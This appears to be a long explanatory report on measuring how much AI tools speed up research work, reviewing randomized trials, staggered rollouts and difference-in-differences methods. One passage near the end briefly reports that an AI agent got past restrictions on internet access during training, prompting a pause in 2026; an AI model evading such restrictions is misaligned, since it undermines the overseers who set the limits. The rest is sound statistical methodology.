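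Agents' success rates vary widely even among well-defined tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents, working alone, succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks that involved launching them, and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. These rates do not measure uplift, but they make it unlikely that the speedup on one task holds for the others. A company that wanted an average speedup for its research would need to sample tasks in the proportions in which its staff do them.

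Task trials also leave out most of the waiting. The pilot measured active human time, which is a sensible measure of labour but not of how long a result takes to arrive. If a researcher spends half an hour setting up an experiment that then runs for six hours, a tool that halves the setup time doubles her speed on the task, but the result arrives only 4% sooner. She may be able to do other work while she waits, but not if her next decision depends on the result or if there is no free compute for another experiment.

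The trials also leave out the time other people spend on a task. METR's 2025 trial counted the time programmers spent responding to reviewers, but not the time the reviewers spent. In Google's trial, the work ended when the tests passed, before any colleague would have reviewed the code.

Finally, the trials measure how quickly people produce a result, but not how valuable it is. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value, and shows that the three can differ widely when people change what they work on. Suppose a researcher with a 40-hour week used to spend one hour making charts, and a new tool makes charts ten times as fast. On her old mix of tasks the uplift is only 1.02, because the tool saves her less than an hour. Since each chart now takes less time, she starts spending two hours a week on charts and makes as many as she could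 have made by hand in twenty. Her new week contains work that would have taken 58 hours without the tool, an uplift of 1.45. The gain in value probably lies between the two figures, because she could always have made the extra charts by hand but hadn't thought them worth the time.

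## What do randomized rollouts among employees show?

In a randomized rollout, the people who get the tool carry on with their ordinary work for weeks or months, so the results can show changes in what they choose to do, such as a researcher making more charts because charts have become easier to make. A trial on single tasks can't show this because the tasks are chosen before the timing begins.

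### Drawing lots for access

In a randomized rollout, a company picks some employees at random from those who could use the tool and switches it on for their accounts. Software companies already log every change to their code, so the company doesn't need to time anyone. The logs also cover the months before the rollout, so analysts can compare how much output changed among employees given the tool and among those not given it. This removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as the gap between a full-time programmer and a manager who rarely codes, and makes the estimate more precise.

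The measured effect of a rollout depends partly on how participants choose to spend the time they save. Suppose an engineer codes for 20 of her 40 hours, and a tool makes her coding 1.25 times as fast. Her usual code now takes 16 hours. If she spends the four spare hours writing more code, her output of code rises by 25%. If she spends two of them on code and two on reviewing colleagues' work, it rises by 12.5%. If she spends all four planning next month's experiments, it doesn't rise at all. A task trial would show the same speedup in all three cases, but a rollout measured by code output would show three different effects and leave out the value of the reviewing and planning.

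### Copilot at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed rollouts of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. The trials took place in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot did little more than suggest code as the programmer typed. Their percentages are therefore out of date, but the trials are still useful examples of what happens when large companies randomize access to a tool.

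The companies ran the trials to decide whether to adopt Copilot and shared the data afterwards, so nobody had registered an analysis plan in advance. Microsoft owns GitHub, and two of the six authors work at Microsoft.

The main outcome was the number of pull requests each programmer completed per week. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before they are added to the shared code. The table shows effects for programmers who started using Copilot because their company offered it, and the intervals and weights are calculated from the published standard errors.

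| | Microsoft | Accenture | Electronics manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| Start | September 2022 | July 2023 | Autumn 2023 |
| Unit of randomization | People and teams | People | Teams |
| How long controls waited | About eight months | Five months | Up to six weeks |
| Change in pull requests | +27% | +18% | +54% |
| 95% interval | 2% to 53% | −19% to 55% | −30% to 138% |
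| Weight in pooled result | 64% | 30% | 6% |

The pooled estimate is a 26% increase, with an interval from 6% to 46%. Each site's weight in that estimate falls with the square of its standard error. Most of the 4,867 programmers worked at the manufacturer, but it received only 6% of the weight because its teams differed in access for just a few weeks. Output also varied widely from week to week. Programmers completed no pull requests in 63% of weeks at Microsoft and 87% at Accenture.

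Microsoft's trial was less informative than its length suggests. In the first two weeks, only 8.5% of the treated programmers signed up for Copilot. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but Microsoft ended the trial early, in April, because people in the control group were asking for Copilot. Much of the evidence therefore comes from a few weeks in the spring. Accenture offered training and asked managers to encourage their staff to use Copilot, and a little over 60% of its treated programmers adopted it.

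Because so many people ignored the offer, its effect on the whole treatment group was small. Before the controls gained access, programmers at Microsoft and Accenture who were offered licences completed 4.7% more pull requests than the controls, with an interval from −2% to 12%. This is the intention-to-treat effect, while the 26% estimate corrects for partial take-up. The smaller figure is the better measure of what handing out licences had done for a company by then, and it is compatible with no effect.

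Accenture abandoned an earlier trial, begun in April 2023, when layoffs removed 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, Cui and colleagues estimate that Copilot reduced pull requests by 39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. They had to assume that nobody in the control group used Copilot before October, because Microsoft had stopped logging usage. Including this trial lowers the pooled effect from 26% to 21%.

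Programmers in the rollouts completed 1.26 times as many pull requests with Copilot. This effect is much smaller than in the task trial by Peng and colleagues, whose participants worked about 2.3 times as fast with the same assistant. Cui and colleagues point out that Copilot may suit some coding tasks less well, and that programmers may not spend all the time they save on writing more code, since coding is only part of their job.

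The experiments also measured code quality, since more pull requests would mean little if the code got worse. At Microsoft, reviewers approved about 10% more of the code submitted to them, and the other measures of quality showed no clear change. At Accenture, programmers compiled their code almost twice as often, but the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 17%. They may have been accepting Copilot's suggestions and compiling to see whether they worked.

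Newer employees at Microsoft seemed to gain more. Their output rose by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, compared with 8% to 13% for people who had been there longer. The difference isn't statistically significant, but it is consistent with METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down more on the tasks they knew best. An AI developer whose research depends on experienced staff couldn't assume those staff would gain as much as the average employee.

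Cui and colleagues also estimated Copilot's effects without random assignment, using who adopted it and when. This gave an increase of 8% at Microsoft (27% in the randomized comparison), 53% at Accenture (18%), and 2% at the manufacturer (54%). The estimates were too low at two companies and too high at the third, so a company couldn't correct such estimates by lowering them all. But all three lie within the randomized comparison's confidence intervals, so the trials are too imprecise to show how large the error is.

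### Alone or in pairs at Procter & Gamble

Inventing a new product is closer to research than most of the programming in those trials. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on this kind of work at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company with about 7,000 research and development staff. The trial was a one-day online workshop on assigned problems, so it didn't measure how people use AI over months of ordinary work. But the problems were real and came from the participants' own business units, and managers were to see the best proposals.

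The published version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* covers 791 employees. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups: 154 people working alone without AI, 155 working alone with it, 115 pairs without it and 126 pairs with it. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. The AI groups used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had an hour of training.

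Experts in business and technology graded each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which group it came from. Each proposal received more than three grades on average. The table gives each group's average quality relative to people working alone without AI, in standard deviations of that group's scores.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | +0.37 |
| In pairs | +0.24 | +0.39 |

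AI clearly helped people who worked alone, and their proposals were about as good as those of pairs without AI. For pairs, AI added only 0.15, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if AI made no difference. The interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.4, so pairs may have gained nothing or as much as individuals did. The comparison of pairs with and without AI is less certain than the one for individuals, but it is the relevant one for a company that already does its research in teams.

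The participants first wrote down five ideas, then chose one and developed it. AI raised the average quality of the five ideas, but it didn't help people choose among them. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. The AI groups still chose better ideas because they had better ones to choose from. In AI research, where testing an idea can use up scarce compute, a bad choice could waste more resources than it did in the workshop.

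The graders didn't know who had used AI, but they might have guessed. People working alone wrote 381 words on average without AI and more than twice as many with it. The researchers found no link between length and marks among participants without AI, but the graders could still have preferred the way AI-written proposals read.

The participants who used AI were 9 percentage points less likely than the control group to expect a place in the top tenth. METR's programmers made the opposite mistake, thinking AI helped them when it slowed them down. People can underestimate as well as overestimate how much AI helps them, so a developer can't correct a staff poll by dividing every answer by the same number.

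### Email, meetings and colleagues' access

At Procter & Gamble, either both members of a pair had AI or neither did, but in most companies one person gets a new tool before the rest of the team. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. They used Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to Microsoft's programs for email, meetings and documents and is separate from the coding assistant. During early sales, each firm could buy no more than 300 licences. Microsoft's marketing team recruited 66 large firms that each agreed to hand out at least 50 licences at random. The lottery gave licences to half of the 7,137 participants. Microsoft asked the firms to keep to this assignment for six months, but some people in the control group got licences anyway. Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent on each activity, but the researchers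 couldn't see the content of the work.

Access to Copilot reduced the time people spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7. People who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours. Time in video meetings barely changed, although people used Copilot most often in meetings. It rose by an estimated five minutes a week, with an interval from almost no change to about ten more minutes, so the trial rules out any sizeable saving from access. People also completed about as many documents as before.

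Dillon and colleagues conclude that people changed the parts of their work that they could change on their own. Anyone can decide how to handle their own inbox, but shortening a meeting requires everyone who attends to agree, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with a licence.

The data on documents fit this account less well. If working alone were what mattered, documents written by one person should have shown the largest time savings. They took as long as before, while documents to which colleagues also contributed took 14% less time. The researchers suggest that shared documents leave more time to save, since they take 12 days on average, and that people may use AI to keep up with their colleagues' edits. A person can keep up with edits alone, so the data don't rule out the account, but it no longer clearly predicts which work will change.

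Total meeting time might also have stayed the same because people moved more work into meetings as meetings became more useful, a possibility raised in a companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025). This could happen even in a team that coordinated perfectly. But the mix of meetings should then have changed, and Dillon and colleagues found little sign of that.

The researchers also tested whether a lack of coordination was holding people back by comparing the half of the sample with more colleagues on Copilot to the other half. If coordination was the problem, the first group should have changed their meetings more, but none of the differences between the halves was significant. Even in the half with more access, though, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average. The trial shows that giving one person a tool leaves the team's meetings as they were, but not what would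 happen if the whole team had the tool and reorganized its work around it.

Workers' employers explained about a quarter of the variation in how much they used Copilot, twice as much as their previous work patterns did. Treated workers used it in 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest. Training and management may account for the differences between firms, but the researchers had no data on either.

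### Rollouts of coding agents

Agents can take over whole tasks, so their effects could differ greatly from those of code completion, but there is little randomized evidence on them. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes studies of people working with coding agents as "emerging but sparse", and the randomized trial it cites is METR's, which randomly assigned tasks instead of people. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) track agent adoption in real projects over time, without random assignment.

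The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* gave several hundred engineers Cursor and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with no limit on licences or usage, which left no one to serve as a control. The Microsoft 365 trial was possible because licences were scarce and a lottery was an easy way to ration them. An AI developer could similarly draw lots for early access whenever it has a new internal model but not enough compute to let everyone use it heavily. The controls would keep the previous model.

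### From access to research progress

These trials show that a large company can randomize access to a tool without disrupting ordinary work, and that access alone changes some of that work within months. They also show that offering a tool to staff can have a much smaller effect than the tool has on those who use it. Staff at an AI developer probably need less persuading to use AI tools than Microsoft's programmers did in 2022, so the gap could be much smaller there.

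None of the trials measured progress in AI research. A pull request is a finished piece of code, and it counts the same whether it runs an experiment that changes a project's direction or one that nobody needed. Hours saved on email may not go into research. The grades at Procter & Gamble come closest because experts judged the quality of ideas, but they judged how promising a proposal looked, not whether the product later worked.

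The trials also didn't change how work was organized. At Accenture and in the Microsoft 365 trial, people who were given the tool shared projects, meetings and reviewers with colleagues who didn't have it. If AI speeds up research mainly by letting teams divide their work differently, such a trial would miss most of the gain. To measure that gain, a developer would have to give the tool to whole teams and allow them months to reorganize, which leaves far fewer units to randomize.

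## What can staggered rollouts and before-and-after comparisons show?

Most companies that adopt an AI tool don't draw lots for it. They do have records of their teams' output before and after the tool arrived, and some teams usually start later than others. Suppose several teams get a new AI agent in the spring, and by autumn their average has risen from 10 experiments a week to 16. A before-and-after comparison attributes all six extra experiments to the agent. But over the same months, the teams still waiting for it went from 10 to 13, perhaps because the company bought more compute. Difference-in-differences subtracts their change from the change in the treated teams:

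(16 − 10) − (13 − 10) = 3

The estimate of three experiments a week is correct only if the treated teams would also have gained three without the agent. In *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018) call this the parallel-trends assumption. It requires that the average outcomes of the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the treatment, but the groups don't have to start from the same level.

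Whether two paths are parallel can depend on whether they are measured in counts or percentages. If the treated teams had gone from 20 to 26 experiments and the others from 10 to 13, the estimated effect would still be three experiments. But both groups would have grown by 30%, so a comparison in percentages would show no effect. The choice matters most when the early teams are much bigger or busier than the rest.

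### When the fastest-improving teams go first

If managers let the most eager teams go first, those teams may already be improving fastest. Suppose the treated teams had gained five experiments a week in the six months before the agent arrived, while the waiting teams had gained three. If each group had kept up its own pace, the treated teams would have reached 15 without the agent, so its true effect is one experiment a week instead of the estimated three. A team that gets the agent after one unusually bad quarter would probably have recovered anyway, which also inflates the estimate.

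Analysts therefore check whether both groups were changing at the same rate in the months before the tool arrived. If they were, the assumption is more plausible. But with only a handful of teams, weekly counts may vary too much to reveal a difference in trends, even one as large as the tool's effect. The check also can't detect a change that starts at the same time as the tool, such as when a new manager brings in the agent and reorganises the team in the same week. People who choose when to start using the tool may start because a demanding project is about to begin. *Beyond Code* (2025) lists project demands, skill and motivation among the factors that make it hard to isolate the effect of a tool people adopt when they like.

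### Drawing lots for the order

A company can avoid this problem by randomizing the order of the rollout. If eight teams start in pairs on four dates, there are 2,520 possible orders. When a lottery picks one of them, keen teams are as likely to go last as first, so early and late starters would on average have changed by the same amount without the agent. The lottery therefore justifies the parallel-trends assumption. A single draw can still produce early and late groups that differ by chance, but Fisher's method from the eight-team example works here too, with the 2,520 orders in place of the 70 draws. If a team starts two months early, an intention-to-treat analysis still uses its assigned start date.

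Randomizing the order doesn't stop teams from reacting to the schedule. A team that expects the agent next month may put off a large piece of coding until then. This lowers its output while it serves as a control and makes the agent look more useful than it is. Callaway and Sant'Anna's basic method assumes there is no such anticipation, according to the survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021). If the waiting teams benefit from other teams' use of the agent, the estimate will be too small, and randomizing doesn't fix this either.

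### Treated teams as controls

For years, the standard way to analyse a staggered rollout was a two-way fixed-effects regression. It allows each team its own baseline and each period its own company-wide shift, then estimates one average effect of having the tool. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that this estimate is a weighted average of all the two-group comparisons in the data. In some of those comparisons, teams that already have the tool serve as controls for teams that are just getting it.

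This is harmless if the effect appears at once and stays the same, but it can mislead badly if the effect grows. In the following example, output would have stayed at 10 experiments without the agent. The agent adds two experiments in a team's first quarter with it and six in the second. Early teams start using it in quarter 2 and late teams in quarter 3.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
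| Early teams | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Late teams | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Between quarters 1 and 2, the early teams gain two experiments and the late teams gain none, which gives a correct estimate of two. Between quarters 2 and 3, the late teams gain two experiments, but the early teams gain four. With the early teams as controls, the agent appears to reduce the late teams' output by two experiments. The regression gives the two comparisons equal weight here, so its estimate is zero, even though the agent helped every team in every quarter that team had it.

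Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator avoids this by using only teams without the tool as controls. For each group of teams that started together, and each later period, it takes the group's change since the last period before it started and subtracts the change over the same time among teams still without the tool. It then averages these effects. If a third group of teams had stayed at 10 throughout, the method would find all three effects in the table (two and six for the early teams, two for the late teams) and average them to 3.3, while the regression would give two. The results are noisier, because each effect comes from a single group of starters, which may be only two teams in a company with eight.

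Without the third group, the method can't estimate anything for quarter 3. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that once every team has the tool, there are no teams without it from which to estimate that period's company-wide shift. The six-experiment effect in the table then can't be measured. Similarly, a rollout that reaches its last team after nine months can't show the tool's effect in a team's second year of use, unless the company holds some teams back for longer.

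### Support staff and open-source projects

In the standard example of a staggered rollout, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its customer support staff an AI assistant in phases. Staff with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, reports that the study covered 5,179 staff and that newer and less-skilled workers gained most, while the assistant did little for the most experienced.

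Customer support suits this design unusually well because thousands of people do similar work, and each resolves enough issues to show a change within weeks. An AI developer has far fewer researchers, and their projects can take months.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined coding agents by studying open-source projects that adopted the Cursor editor. It identified 806 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, whose files showed that someone had configured Cursor. Most did so between August 2024 and March 2025. The study matched these with 1,380 projects that hadn't adopted Cursor but had the same main programming language and similar activity over the preceding months.

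Their main method, called imputation, also avoids using treated projects as controls. It fits a model only to months without Cursor, uses the model to predict what each adopter would have produced without Cursor, and subtracts that prediction from what the project actually produced. By this estimate, adopters added 29% more lines of code, with an interval from about 4% to 58%. Their number of commits (saved sets of changes) rose by only 3%, which is not statistically significant. The gains came almost entirely in the first two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and a measure of the code's complexity rose by 42%, and these increases lasted.

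He and colleagues also ran the other two methods on the same data, so the study shows how much the choice matters:

| | Two-way fixed effects | Imputation | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +18% | +3% | −1% |
| Lines added | +83% | +29% | +54% |
| Code complexity | +26% | +42% | −4% |

Only the regression finds a significant rise in commits, and the researchers think this is probably due to bias from using projects that had already adopted Cursor as controls. The same bias understated the effect in the eight-team company's table, where the effect grew over time, but overstates it here because Cursor's effect faded. Early adopters were losing their initial gain as later ones started, which made the later ones look better by comparison. The finding on complexity is less certain than the one on lines of code, because it disappears under Callaway and Sant'Anna's method.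 The researchers suspect this method was too noisy, since many of their groups of adopters contained fewer than 100 projects.

A configuration file shows only that someone tried Cursor. Many projects may have dropped it soon afterward, though the researchers still found higher output in months when people were editing the Cursor files. Projects in the control group may also have used other AI tools. The estimates therefore describe the effect of setting up Cursor compared with ordinary practice at the time. A company could reduce both problems by logging who uses which tool.

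### From 2.09 to 1.46

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* used logs to follow 802 programmers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active programmer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

That ratio is a before-and-after comparison. The researchers also made a controlled comparison, in which they compared the change in each programmer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Because the researchers used a two-way fixed-effects regression, these colleagues included people already using AI as well as people who hadn't started. Their main estimate is that by April 2026, AI had raised a programmer's output to 1.46 times what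 it would otherwise have been. On a log scale, this is about half of the growth from 21.2 to 44.3.

Even 1.46 may be too high. Only a jump of about 12% came when programmers started using AI. The rest comes from the finding that output kept rising as people accumulated AI-written code, and the researchers treat this as an association, because people who produce more also accumulate more. When they instead estimated one average effect over all months of use, the answer depended on the method:

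| Method | Change in pull requests |
|---|---|
| Regression with one company-wide shift after the June 2025 goal | +42% |
| Regression with a separate shift for each month | +22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | +18%, not significant |
| Imputation | +14%, not significant at the 5% level |

The researchers argue that the last two methods understate AI's effect because they treat the company-wide rise in output in early 2026 as a general time trend instead of an effect of AI. But programmers who hadn't started using AI also produced more in those months, and a control group is meant to remove growth that everyone shares. The argument would be stronger if AI had also caused the control group's growth. This is possible, since 36 of the 113 programmers with no logged AI use had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made.

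The estimates from the two regressions may also be too high because a person counts as an AI user only in months when they used the tools. People probably use a coding tool most in months when they have a lot of code to write, so some of the apparent effect could come from ordinary variation in workload.

The company's goal applied to everyone from the same date, so the researchers could not separate its effect from other changes at the time. They had the same problem with new AI models. They looked for jumps in output after three releases of Claude models and, as a check, after an invented release in August 2025. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. An AI developer that gives each new model to all its staff on the same day would have the same trouble measuring the model's effect.

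### Controls from the year before

By 2025, a programmer who seemed not to use AI might be using it privately, so *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used controls from an earlier period. The study covered more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub and identified when each started using an AI tool, partly from Microsoft's internal data. It matched each adopter with a programmer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier and never adopted the tool, then compared how the two programmers' output changed over the following 30 weeks.

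This matching accounts for seasonal changes such as holidays. Lasting differences between the two years also cancel out, because the researchers measure each person's output relative to the preceding eleven weeks. But anything else that made output grow faster during 2025 than during 2024 would count as an effect of AI.

Code completion raised weekly commits by 36%, agents that work alongside the programmer added a further 109%, and agents that work on their own added 34%. The often-quoted 180% increase is the sum of these three effects, which come from different groups of adopters. The figure for code completion also dates from 2022, so nobody in the study went from no AI to all three tools. Releases, which are finished versions of software that programmers publish, rose by about 30% in total, 10% from code completion and 20% from agents that work alongside the programmer.

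The percentages average each programmer's own change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. The least active quarter gained far more than the rest. Among the most active quarter, who made about 21 commits a week, agents that work alongside the programmer raised commits by 62%. That figure is probably a better guide to the effect on full-time engineers at an AI developer than the 109% average.

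The main threat is that people take up a new tool when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to two products that don't use AI. Programmers who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, were much more active, but only for a few weeks. Programmers who started using Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, still made 23% more commits after several months. Docker may have made them more productive, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias. A bias of that size would leave most of the 109% increase in commits, but it could explain all of the 20% increase in releases if it affected releases as much.

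The researchers also note that their result for code completion agrees with the randomized Copilot trials at Microsoft, Accenture and the electronics manufacturer. The matched estimate for pull requests, which the trials measured, is 11%. This is less than half the trials' pooled estimate of 26% but within their interval of 6% to 46%, which is too wide for a strict test of the matching.

### Losing access

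A sudden loss of access can serve as a natural experiment because users don't choose when it happens, so they can't time it around their workload. In 2023, Italy abruptly banned ChatGPT over data protection. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, applied difference-in-differences to the daily output of more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Less experienced users in Italy produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. The paper's first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), had reported a short-lived fall in productivity. *Beyond Code* summarises the overall effect in the later version as not significant within a short window.

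Episodes like the ban are hard to interpret even with a good control group. ChatGPT was only a few months old, and people in Italy could get around the ban by hiding their location. The result also reflects people's first days without the tool, when they may have postponed some work or switched to tasks that didn't need it. Losing a tool for a week can therefore have a very different effect from never having had it.

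Outages are even shorter. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reports a startup founder's claim that productivity in Silicon Valley dropped by 90% after Claude failed on 24 February. The claim is an anecdote, but even a measured drop of that size would be weak evidence of AI's effect over a month, because an engineer whose agent stops halfway through a task may wait for it to come back and finish the work that evening.

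OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted longer and affected AI research directly. In August, the company paused internal work with its Astra model that didn't meet stricter security controls, Reuters reported. In September, after an agent got past restrictions on internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

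A fall in research output after these pauses would not measure how much the models had been helping. The September pause also stopped training runs and evaluations, which are part of the research, and engineers probably moved to security work too. An analyst could compare teams that had relied heavily on the paused models with teams that had used them little, but the heavy users may also have been the teams whose training runs stopped. This comparison would need internal records of which teams lost which models and when, so outsiders could not make it without OpenAI's help.

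A developer in this position could get a better comparison by restoring teams' access to the models in random order over several weeks. The teams still waiting would serve as controls, and the training runs could resume for everyone at once. The waiting teams would still have older models, so the comparison would measure what the newest ones add.

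## Which research outcomes can be measured, and how many teams does a trial need?

A lottery can give a company two comparable groups of teams, but the company still has to decide which outcomes to compare. The table lists five options, with rough timings for a large AI developer.

| Outcome | How soon it appears | How a team could inflate it | How close it is to progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | Days | Split the work into smaller tasks | Distant, since pointless tasks count too |
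| Experiments run | Days to weeks | Run small or near-identical experiments | Distant, since the count ignores what the team learned |
| Blind-graded research reports | Weeks to months | Polish the writing and oversell the result | Moderate, since graders judge only how a result looks |
| Adopted improvements | Months | Test many weak ideas and wait for lucky results | Close, if the gains are real |
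| Compute saved at equal model performance | Months, with extra training runs | Pick a weak baseline or a favourable scale | Closest, but only for some teams |

Counts of tasks and experiments are especially unreliable when the tool is an AI agent. An agent can launch ten near-identical experiments with almost no human effort, so the count rises tenfold even though the team learns little more. The counts are still useful as an early sign that teams are using the tool.

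Graded reports suit a company whose teams do very different work. Every team could write up its main result at the end of a quarter, and experts elsewhere in the company could grade the reports without knowing which teams had the AI tool. At Procter & Gamble, the proposals written with AI were much longer, so graders may have been able to tell which ones they were. A strict length limit and a standard format would make this less likely.

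An adopted improvement is a change the company builds into its next model or its training code. The company has its own reasons to adopt only changes that work, but the tests it relies on are noisy. *Rewarding Noise* (2026) models product teams that choose how many features to test and how risky to make them. With fixed resources, running more tests leaves less for each one, so each estimate is noisier.

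Suppose a company adopts any change with a measured gain above 1%, and a team tests one useless idea with a typical error of 0.5%. The idea passes about 2% of the time. If the team splits the same resources among four useless ideas, the typical error doubles to 1%, and each idea passes about 16% of the time. The team can then expect 0.6 adopted changes per round instead of 0.02, although none of its ideas work. Even honest teams produce some false winners. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) notes that when firms test thousands of features, the winners tend to be a mixture of good features and lucky draws. A company can correct for this by rerunning the test of each adopted change and counting only the gain measured in the rerun.

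Compute saved at equal performance is the most direct measure of better training methods. If the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a given score and the new one needs 50, the gain is a factor of 2. Chan and colleagues propose tracking this figure from year to year because it directly measures AI progress. But it leaves out teams that work on safety or evaluation, and it depends on the performance level at which the company measures it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest performance target and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one.

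The gains from different changes also don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from the individual changes they tested and got a factor of 21.7, but the changes together gave only 7.9. A company that credited each team with its own gain could therefore overstate what the treatment group achieved. It should set the target, scale and baseline before the trial, and test each group's changes both individually and together.

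### Two years for a result

Real research outcomes can take years to measure. In *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026) registered a randomized trial of an AI tool that gives detailed feedback on research papers. Under the amended plan in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists file trial plans in advance, the trial was due to start on 11 May 2026 and run for 24 months, with PhD students and economists within five years of their doctorate. Its full results can't arrive before mid-2028, and an AI developer would probably have replaced the tool several times by then.

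The control group gets the tool after 12 months, so access can be compared with no access only during the first year. A year is a short time for a paper to go from draft to journal. The original plan counted accepted and published articles among its main outcomes, but the amended plan relies on earlier outcomes, such as new working papers, invitations to revise and resubmit, and the rate at which editors reject papers without sending them to reviewers.

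The researchers also plan to have the AI tool score everyone's papers from 0 to 100. People in the treatment group will have had more time to revise their papers to fit the tool's feedback, so they could score higher even if their papers are no better. The researchers acknowledge in their registered plan that the score measures compliance with the tool, not scientific validity. An AI developer that used its own model to grade research reports would have the same problem.

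A developer doesn't have to wait for journal publication, and many of its experiments finish within days. But it may not learn whether an improvement works at full scale until its next large training run, which could be months away.

### A few results with most of the value

Research outcomes are also very uneven. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing and found extremely heavy tails, meaning that a few ideas had far larger effects than the rest. The blog post *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes their estimate that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains. Gains from better training methods may be similarly uneven. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a log scale, to two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between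 model size and training data. They extrapolated this figure from small models, so it is uncertain.

When a few results are worth far more than the rest, the difference between two groups' averages depends heavily on which group happens to get them. Suppose five teams work for a quarter with a tool that has no effect, and five work without it. Nine of the ten teams produce results worth 1 each, and the tenth makes a discovery worth 91. If the tenth team is in the treatment group, the treated teams average 19 and the controls average 1, so the tool appears to multiply output by 19. If it is in the control group, the tool appears to cut output by about 95%.

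More teams would normally reduce this problem, but the Bing data suggest a distribution with tails so heavy that its variance is infinite, and the usual confidence interval relies on a finite variance. If the value of AI research were as unevenly distributed, an interval for the difference in average value would be unreliable at any number of teams a company could have.

An old explanation for why research output is so uneven is that success requires completing many independent subtasks. Building on work by the physicist William Shockley, Montroll and Shlesinger (1982) show in *On 1/f noise and other distributions with long tails* that output then follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Small advantages multiply, so a researcher who is 1.25 times as good as a colleague at each of eight steps produces about six times as much.

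### Logs and ranks

Taking logs, as analysts do with completion times, greatly reduces the influence of one huge result. In the ten-team example, averaging logs puts the group with the discovery at 2.5 times the controls' output instead of 19 times. Using ranks reduces the influence further. If we pair each of the five treated teams with each of the five controls, the team with the discovery wins its five pairings and the other 20 are ties, whether the discovery is worth 2 or 2,000.

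An analysis of logs estimates the typical percentage change in a team's output, and an analysis of ranks estimates how often a treated team beats a control team. Neither estimates the change in total value. Suppose a different tool doubles the output of the nine ordinary teams and does nothing for the tenth. On the log scale, average output rises by a factor of almost 1.9, but total value rises only from 100 to 109. A tool that only made rare discoveries more likely could be extremely valuable but barely change the log average. A sensible compromise is to use logs for the main test and describe the largest results in each group separately, without claiming that a single trial can show what caused them.

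Logs also don't work for teams with no output, since zero has no logarithm. Analysts sometimes add a small number to every count, but the result then depends on the number they choose. If a team goes from no adopted improvements to one, the change is a doubling if they add 1 and an elevenfold increase if they add 0.1. Ranks avoid this problem, and so do outcomes that every team has, such as grades.

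### How many teams?

The number of teams a trial needs depends on its statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For a difference in average log output, the usual formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / (ln R)²

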